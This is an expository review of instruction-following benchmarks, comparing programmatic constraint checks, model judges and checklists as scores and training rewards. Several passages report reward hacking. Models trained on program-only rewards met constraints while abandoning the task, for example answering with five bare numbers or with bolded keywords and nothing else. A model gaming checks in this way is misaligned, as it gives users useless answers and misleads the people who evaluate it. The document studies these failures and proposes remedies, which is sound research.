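GPT-4's failures were also unusually concentrated. If it had met each of the five constraints independently 72.3% of the time, it would have met all five only about 20% of the time, far below the 61.9% in the table. Responses that missed any constraint must have missed 3.6 of the five on average. One likely reason is that many of the closed tasks have a single correct answer, so a wrong answer fails every constraint at once. On such tasks the soft rate adds little to the hard rate.

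### More constraints at once

Later benchmarks raised the number of constraints and used only programs to check them. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models 1 to 12 constraints at a time, drawn from 36 types. One prompt asks for a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

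With one constraint, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. With eight, they met each constraint 40.7% of the time on average, but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. Vasileva found that the average pass rate per constraint follows a simple formula closely:

pass rate with *k* constraints = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each added constraint thus lowers the chance of meeting any given constraint by about 8% of its previous value. The hard rate falls much faster because it is roughly the product of the separate rates. Vasileva tested whether particular pairs of constraints interfere with each other and found that failures were nearly independent.

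The average combines very different models, which can explain why the 5.7% is well above the rate expected from independent failures, 0.407 to the eighth power, or less than 0.1%. If one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, their average is 50%, but the first will meet all eight constraints 43% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 15 models, stayed above 50% with up to six constraints. Twelve of the models had fallen below 50% by the third constraint.

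Some of the weakest results may be due to the test's format. Models had to put their answer between two tags, and when the tags were missing the program checked the whole output, which could include the model's working. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often left out the tags and had the two lowest average pass rates per constraint, at 15.5% and 22.4%.

Asking models to plan before writing didn't help. When they could correct their response or take the best of five attempts, they handled only one or two more constraints.

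ComplexIF found a similar decline in conversations of four to ten user turns, using constraints from IFBench. Across 14 models, an average of 33.4% of responses met every constraint when a task had one, 20.5% when it had two and 12.5% when it had three. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of tasks. The pass rate per constraint didn't fall, staying between 33% and 40%.

The way Xu and colleagues selected tasks might have made the decline less steep. They kept a task only if a strong model met all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. This ensured every task was possible, but it probably also removed many combinations of difficult constraints.

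Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the failures in these conversations, because models met constraints from the opening message as often as those from the latest one. Longer conversations may be different. Kutomanov cites a 50-turn test in which accuracy fell by more than 38% when several constraints applied at once, though a model judge did the checking. In ComplexIF, reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%.

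Models do better when each constraint applies to one part of a document. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write documents from an outline, with separate constraints for each section. Programs checked some constraints, and a model judge checked others, such as what a section had to cover. On short documents, GPT-5.5's average score fell only from 0.97 with few constraints to 0.93 with the most, while Claude Fable 5's fell from 0.92 to 0.81 and that of the much smaller GPT-5 nano fell from 0.71 to 0.47. Like the soft rate, these scores give partial credit, so they can stay high even if few documents meet every constraint.

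GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.71 when the constraints applied to the whole document, even though there were far fewer of them. GPT-5 nano had the same average, and Kimi K3 did best, at 0.84. The number of constraints is therefore a rough measure of difficulty, which also depends on how much text each constraint covers.

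## Where constraint checks fall short, and how they are combined with judges

A response can pass every programmatic check without answering the question. Surge AI (2025), a data-labelling company, illustrates this with a request in the style of IFEval for a research proposal on how language changes. The proposal must have at least 250 words, no commas and no letter "c". The ban on "c" rules out "communication", "change" and "lexical", which a linguist would probably want to use. A page of nonsense about migrating birds could still pass all three checks.

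Surge AI also objects that the instructions people give and the ones a program can verify have "almost no overlap". No short program can decide whether a customer service reply sounds professional, or whether three suggested restaurants suit a vegetarian. The objection is partly right but exaggerated. Programs could check about a fifth of the judged criteria in ComplexIF, and some of IFBench's constraints came from users describing what they had asked models to do. Surge AI has a stake in this argument because it helped Meta build AdvancedIF, a rival benchmark with expert-written criteria. But Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, concede that their constraints can seem "unnatural or contrived".

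Programmatic checks are still worth using despite both objections. If an app has room for only 20 words, the limit matters, and a program can check it better than any judge. But the checks need to be paired with a measure of answer quality, and often they aren't. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that Artificial Analysis, and several developers in their technical reports, assess instruction following using only IFBench's constraint scores.

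### Full marks for almost nothing

To see what those scores miss, Yoon and colleagues had leading models answer IFBench's requests with and without the added constraints. Three model judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the underlying request. Without the constraints, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation and scored 9.33. When the same request also called for exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges gave this response 2.00, but the checking program gave it full credit.

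All the models in this comparison answered well without constraints. Those that met the most constraints tended to lose the most quality when constraints were added.

Some loss of judged quality is unavoidable. If every fifth word must be in French, even the best response will look odd to a judge rating it as an answer to the original question. But DeepSeek's response could have met its constraint without this loss, because a full explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers. The recent rise in IFBench scores may therefore come partly from responses that would be useless to the person asking.

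### Training on checkable constraints

The problem gets worse when developers use the same programs as a training reward. Pyatkin and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family, which had already been through preference training, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for each constraint it met. They measured the effect on IFEval, IFBench and the judge-scored AlpacaEval:

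| Training reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Programs only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Programs and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

With programs alone, the model met many more constraints but lost over a third of its AlpacaEval score. Its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points, so it had kept most of its underlying ability but learned to put the constraint before the task. In an extreme example, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required several keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighted text. The response was a long string of the keywords in bold, with no answer to the question.

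The last row of the table shows the researchers' remedy. A response that earned any credit from the programs gained an extra point if a general reward model scored it above 7, and lost half a point otherwise. This reversed most of the drop on AlpacaEval but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Some of the gain that disappeared may have had little value, if it came from responses like the one about the flower shop.

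Yoon and colleagues repeated the program-only training on five small models or settings, and in every one constraint scores rose while quality fell. On average, the IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 and the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. They also compared three pairs of public models from the OLMo 3 family. In each pair, the version after reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before it, although that training also covered other tasks.

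The constraints can't explain the whole drop in quality. On prompts where a model passed the checks both before and after training, quality still fell by an average of 1.26 points, even though the better answers from before training had met the same constraints.

The judges' preference for longer responses might explain some of it. In one of the five settings, the average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152, and no people rated the responses. But Goldstein and colleagues, who built the LIFT benchmark, saw a similar collapse without using a judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on IFTrain, the training set released with IFBench. The model's median response fell from 114 words to 18 while its reward reached the maximum, and some responses contained little besides the required words.

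CALIF, the remedy Yoon and colleagues propose, uses the original model's probabilities instead of a judge. It measures the probability that model assigns to a response when the constraints are removed from the user's request. For example, "No. 0 1 2 3 4," has a low probability as a reply to a request for an explanation. CALIF sets a probability range for each prompt using two responses from the original model, one written with the constraints and one without. A new response that passes at least one check earns a small bonus if its probability falls within that range.

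The range's upper limit matters as much as its lower one. When the researchers rewarded higher probability without an upper limit, one model began repeating predictable phrases, its responses more than tripled in length, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF therefore gives no reward to a response above the range. With both limits in place, the average IFBench score across the five settings rose to 34.6. The gain was less than half that from program-only training, but quality stayed at 4.59.

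CALIF also helped with constraints that programs can't check. In four of the five FollowBench settings, it raised the share of responses that met every constraint. Training with program checks alone lowered that share in four of the five, though by less than a percentage point in two of them.

### When the program is wrong

Programs apply the same rule every time, but the rule can be wrong. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found a small number of faulty cases in IFEval. One prompt asks for the "#" character at least four times, but the program that checks it can count only the letters a to z. Another tells the model to repeat a sentence that contains commas and also to avoid commas, so no model can pass without disobeying part of the prompt.

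*CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, includes an audit of 100 program verdicts. A person who hadn't seen the verdicts agreed with 92 of them. The other eight were responses that the program failed and the person passed. One had enough connecting words, but some of them weren't on the program's list. None of the 53 passes was wrong, but the sample is small enough that the true rate of wrong passes could still be around 5%.

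If programs mostly err by rejecting good responses, a model's score will be somewhat too low, but a pass can be trusted. Programs that check mathematical answers seem to err in the same direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, cites an audit which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, often because the program had mishandled notation or formatting. That rate may not apply to constraint checks, since most of them don't compare a response with a known answer as those programs do.

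Wrong passes are rarer but more dangerous in training, because a model can learn to produce responses that wrongly pass. The same review describes a checker that, when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, accepted answers that were off by one.

### Extending yes-or-no checks to meaning

A checklist keeps the yes-or-no form of a programmatic check but lets a person or a model judge decide the items that a program can't. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, give an example that needs both. The user wants a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses no more than ten different letters, followed by a list of those letters. Three of the responses compare as follows:

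| Response | Meaningful | 8 words or more | 10 letters or fewer | Lists the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She sees bees at the tree." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat." (with list) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I see three green trees in the street." (with list) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program can check the last three columns, but the first needs a reader. The sentence about trees ranks above the other two because it meets every requirement they meet and at least one more. Ranking the other two against each other would require deciding which requirements matter more, so the benchmark doesn't rank them.

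IF-RewardBench uses this rule to test judges. It contains 842 requests with an average of 5.4 constraints and about seven responses each. Programs or trained students decided whether each response met each constraint, and annotators removed ambiguous comparisons. A model judge then either went through the constraints one by one, so that a response's score was the share it met, or compared whole responses in pairs without a checklist. The table shows how well the resulting rankings matched the correct ones, using Kendall's tau:

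| Judge | Constraint by constraint | Overall comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 0.054 |

Ignoring ties, a judge with a tau of 0.609 puts about 80% of pairs in the right order, and one with a tau of 0.755 about 88%. Every judge tested with both methods did better on average with the checklist. On single-message requests, however, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.561 with the checklist and 0.589 without it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also did slightly better without it. For these two judges, the checklist's advantage came entirely from longer conversations and from requests governed by a developer's standing instructions, where a judge without a checklist first has to work out which requirements still apply.

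The judges' main weakness was that they missed violations. Responses met about three quarters of the constraints, so a judge that approved everything would be right most of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as good as people at recognising when a response had met a constraint (an F1 of 0.909 against 0.923). The gap was wider for violations (0.681 against 0.744), and Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.335 on violations.

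Model judges did best on constraints about numbers and formats. They did worst, and fell furthest behind people, on constraints about style and the user's situation. Wen, Niu and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict may not suit such constraints. A reply can be fairly formal, or formal except for one joke, but with a checklist the judge has to mark it as either formal or not formal.

### Where judges match people

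On a different kind of checklist, model judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find and fix the flaws in real design proposals for software such as Linux and Kubernetes. Its checklists contain 1,726 criteria drawn from reviews of the proposals by the projects' own experts. Two people and three models marked 28 responses, with each person making 852 decisions. The two people agreed on 89.6% of them, and a single verdict from a model agreed with a person's 89.9% of the time on average. The kappas were 0.75 between the two people and 0.74 between a model and a person.

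Combining nine verdicts, three from each model, into a panel helped only a little. The panel agreed with one person on 92.4% of criteria and with the other on 89.7%. Where the two people agreed with each other, the panel matched them 95.8% of the time.

The SLR-Eval result looks much better than the one from IF-RewardBench, probably in part because of the criteria. Whether a response points out that two jobs could block each other is a narrower question than whether it has the right tone. SLR-Eval also used newer judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash), so some of the gap found with Gemini 3 Pro may have closed since. Nobody has run both sets of judges on both benchmarks, so how much each difference contributes is unknown.

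### Dividing the work between programs and judges

A judge that has to decide everything will make mistakes on items that a program could settle by counting. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, NSVIF, that automatically divides the work between code and a model judge. A language model first breaks the request into constraints and notes how they relate, for example that the response must satisfy either one or another. It then sorts them into those that code can check, for which it writes short programs, and those that depend on meaning, for which it writes questions for the model judge. Finally, a logic solver combines the results into a single verdict.

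The researchers tested this on 820 responses, 391 of which followed their instructions completely. All three methods in the table used GPT-4.1:

| Method | Bad responses approved (of 429) | Good responses rejected (of 391) |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict from the judge | 347 | 2 |
| Separate constraints, all decided by the judge | 81 | 49 |
| Separate constraints, divided between programs and the judge | 23 | 18 |

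The plain judge approved about four fifths of the responses that broke an instruction. Splitting the request into constraints produced most of the improvement, and the programs then removed most of the remaining errors. The test suits this approach well, though, because Su and colleagues built it themselves with eight types of constraint that code can check and only two that depend on meaning. They chose those two, topic and tone, because they were the least subjective.

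The remaining errors show that a language model can cause even a correct program to give a wrong result. In all 23 wrong approvals, GPT-4.1 altered the response while passing it to the program, and the altered version met the constraint. An ordinary program that reads the response directly can't make this mistake. Of the 18 wrong rejections, 12 came from the judge's verdicts on meaning.

NSVIF also needs a capable model. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, its F1 score was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the same model used as a plain judge. GPT-4o-mini sorted constraints into the wrong group in 508 of the 820 cases. For example, it might check whether a text was about education by writing a program that only searched for the word "education".

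Programs can also help train a better judge. In *IF-CRITIC* (2026), Wen, Niu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write verdicts, with explanations, on whether responses met each item on a checklist. Language models count badly, so for any item about length, a program measured the relevant text and DeepSeek-R1 revised its verdict to match the measurement. The researchers filtered these verdicts and trained a 14-billion-parameter model, IF-Critic, to imitate them.

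IF-Critic's average F1 across four test sets was 0.866, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 0.857. Leaving out the counting step lowered its score on all four. But the counting program is used only during training, so afterwards IF-Critic has to estimate lengths itself. On the test set where programs supplied the correct verdicts, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, at 0.930 against 0.895. For checking a word limit, running the program is cheaper and more accurate than asking either model.

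### Checklists as a training reward

Developers can also use checklist scores as a training reward, as Mahmoud and colleagues did in their experiments. Viswanathan and colleagues introduced one such method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), in 2025. Training can either make responses with above-average scores more likely, or pair the best response with the worst and teach the model to prefer the best.

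Wen, Niu and colleagues did this with IF-Critic as the judge. A 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family improved from 76.1% to 81.9% on the opening turn of Multi-IF, a benchmark that uses programs to check constraints. Because those programs had no part in the reward, this is good evidence that the model learned to follow instructions better and not merely to get higher scores from IF-Critic. The researchers report no loss of general ability. Training with a larger judge, QwQ-32B, took about three times as long per step and raised the score only to 78.6%.

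Whether a checklist protects answer quality depends on what is on it. The checklists in LIFT's training set include what each section of a document has to say, and these items carry most of the reward. A document that is correctly formatted but empty scores close to zero. Goldstein and colleagues found that a model trained this way kept writing at a normal length, unlike the one they trained on IFTrain. The two also did differently on outside tests:

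| Training data | Change on IFBench | Change on AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|
| IFTrain (programs only) | +16.0 points | −1.8 points |
| LIFT (programs and judged content) | +0.8 points | +0.9 points |

The changes on AdvancedIF are small, and the two training sets cover different topics. Still, a developer who looked only at IFBench would pick the model whose median response had shrunk to a few dozen words. The weak point of LIFT's checklists is the judge. Its verdicts matched people's with an F1 of 0.73, so a model trained for long enough might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

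### One request, three scores

FollowBench's question about the daytime moon can show how programs, a checklist and an overall comparison might work together. Suppose the user wants a table with the columns "Reason" and "Explanation", at most 20 words per explanation, and language that a ten-year-old can follow. Three models respond:

- Model A gives the 41-word explanation of the moon's brightness, plus a short row saying that the moon is often above the horizon during the day.
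- Model B gives only the 12-word explanation that the moon reflects enough sunlight to be visible against the blue sky.
- Model C writes that the moon glows in the daytime because it is extremely hot.

The programs run first. One looks for a table with the right columns, and the other counts the words in each explanation. Next, a judge answers four yes-or-no questions, each in a separate request. Last, the judge compares each response with a fixed baseline response, in both orders, and decides which is better overall. The results might be:

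| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table has the right columns | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Explanations have 20 words or fewer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| **Programmatic checks** | **1 of 2** | **2 of 2** | **2 of 2** |
| Says that the moon reflects sunlight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says that the moon can be up during the day | Yes | No | No |
| Contains no false statements | Yes | Yes | No |
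| Suits a ten-year-old | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Checklist** | **4 of 4** | **3 of 4** | **1 of 4** |
| **Overall comparison with the baseline** | **Win** | **Tie** | **Loss** |

If only programs scored the responses, Model C would tie with Model B for first place, even though C's explanation is false. Model A would win on the overall comparison alone, despite breaking the word limit. Adding the first two scores doesn't help much, because Models A and B both meet five of the six requirements, and the total doesn't show that A is too long and B is incomplete. Someone whose app cuts off text after 20 words needs B, while a parent who wants a good explanation would probably be happier with A.

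Reporting the three scores separately lets each reader make that choice. Over a few hundred requests, each model would have a pass rate from the programs, a pass rate from the checklist and a win rate against the baseline. A developer comparing two versions of a model could then see whether a higher pass rate from the programs came with a drop in the other two scores, as it did for the models trained only on checkable constraints.

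The training algorithm, however, needs a single number, so someone has to choose how to weight the checks against the judge's score. One option is to give a response credit for quality only if it passes the programs' checks. But applied strictly, this rule would give Model A nothing for a response that is excellent apart from its length, and the model would have little to learn from early in training, when few responses pass.

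The overall comparison reintroduces all the judge biases described earlier, but it is the only one of the three scores that can reflect a strength nobody thought to put on the list, such as a helpful analogy to a lamp in a lit room.

### Who writes the checklist

The first requirement in the moon checklist, that the answer mention reflected sunlight, isn't in the user's request, so someone who knows the answer had to add it. Checklists therefore tend to combine requirements the user stated with ones that an expert, or a model used in place of one, thinks a good answer should meet.

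Models are good at extracting stated requirements. When the IF-Critic team inspected 1,000 checklists from the generator they had trained, 99.3% of the individual constraints and 97.5% of the complete lists were correct. Requirements that depend on expertise are harder to extract. For SLR-Eval, three models listed the problems and solutions in the experts' own discussion of each proposal, and another model merged the lists and refined the wording. Graduate-level researchers then reviewed all 1,709 criteria and changed or dropped 412 (24%).

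A response may contain a good point that is missing from the experts' list. SLR-Eval neither rewards nor penalizes points outside the list, because its judges can't reliably tell a new insight from a bad idea. An agent that noticed a serious flaw nobody else had seen would therefore get no credit for it.

A checklist that only gives credit also encourages a model to list everything it can, because some of it may match. SLR-Eval therefore subtracts credit when a response contradicts the experts' conclusions. This lowered the score of one version of xAI's Grok 4.6 from 0.304 to 0.223. The medical checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues used in training had little protection of this kind.

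The final score also depends on the chosen weights, which can't be seen from the score alone. In one part of an SLR-Eval checklist, an agent meets two of three criteria, including the most important one. With weights of 2, 1 and 3, it scores (2 + 0 + 3) / 6 = 0.83, but with equal weights it would score 0.67. Three models proposed the weights, and researchers inspected them and settled any ties.

The hardest requirements to list are the ones users expect a model to infer. In one of Surge AI's examples, a user mentions having torn a knee ligament a few weeks ago, then asks for an exercise plan to look good at a wedding in two months. The second message doesn't mention the knee, so a plan full of squats and sprints would pass a checklist based on that message alone. In another example, a traveller wants to be back at the hotel by 8 p.m. after dinner in a town 40 minutes away. The plan must have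 them leave by 7:20, a time that isn't stated in the conversation. A program could easily check the departure time, but someone would first have to work out that it mattered.
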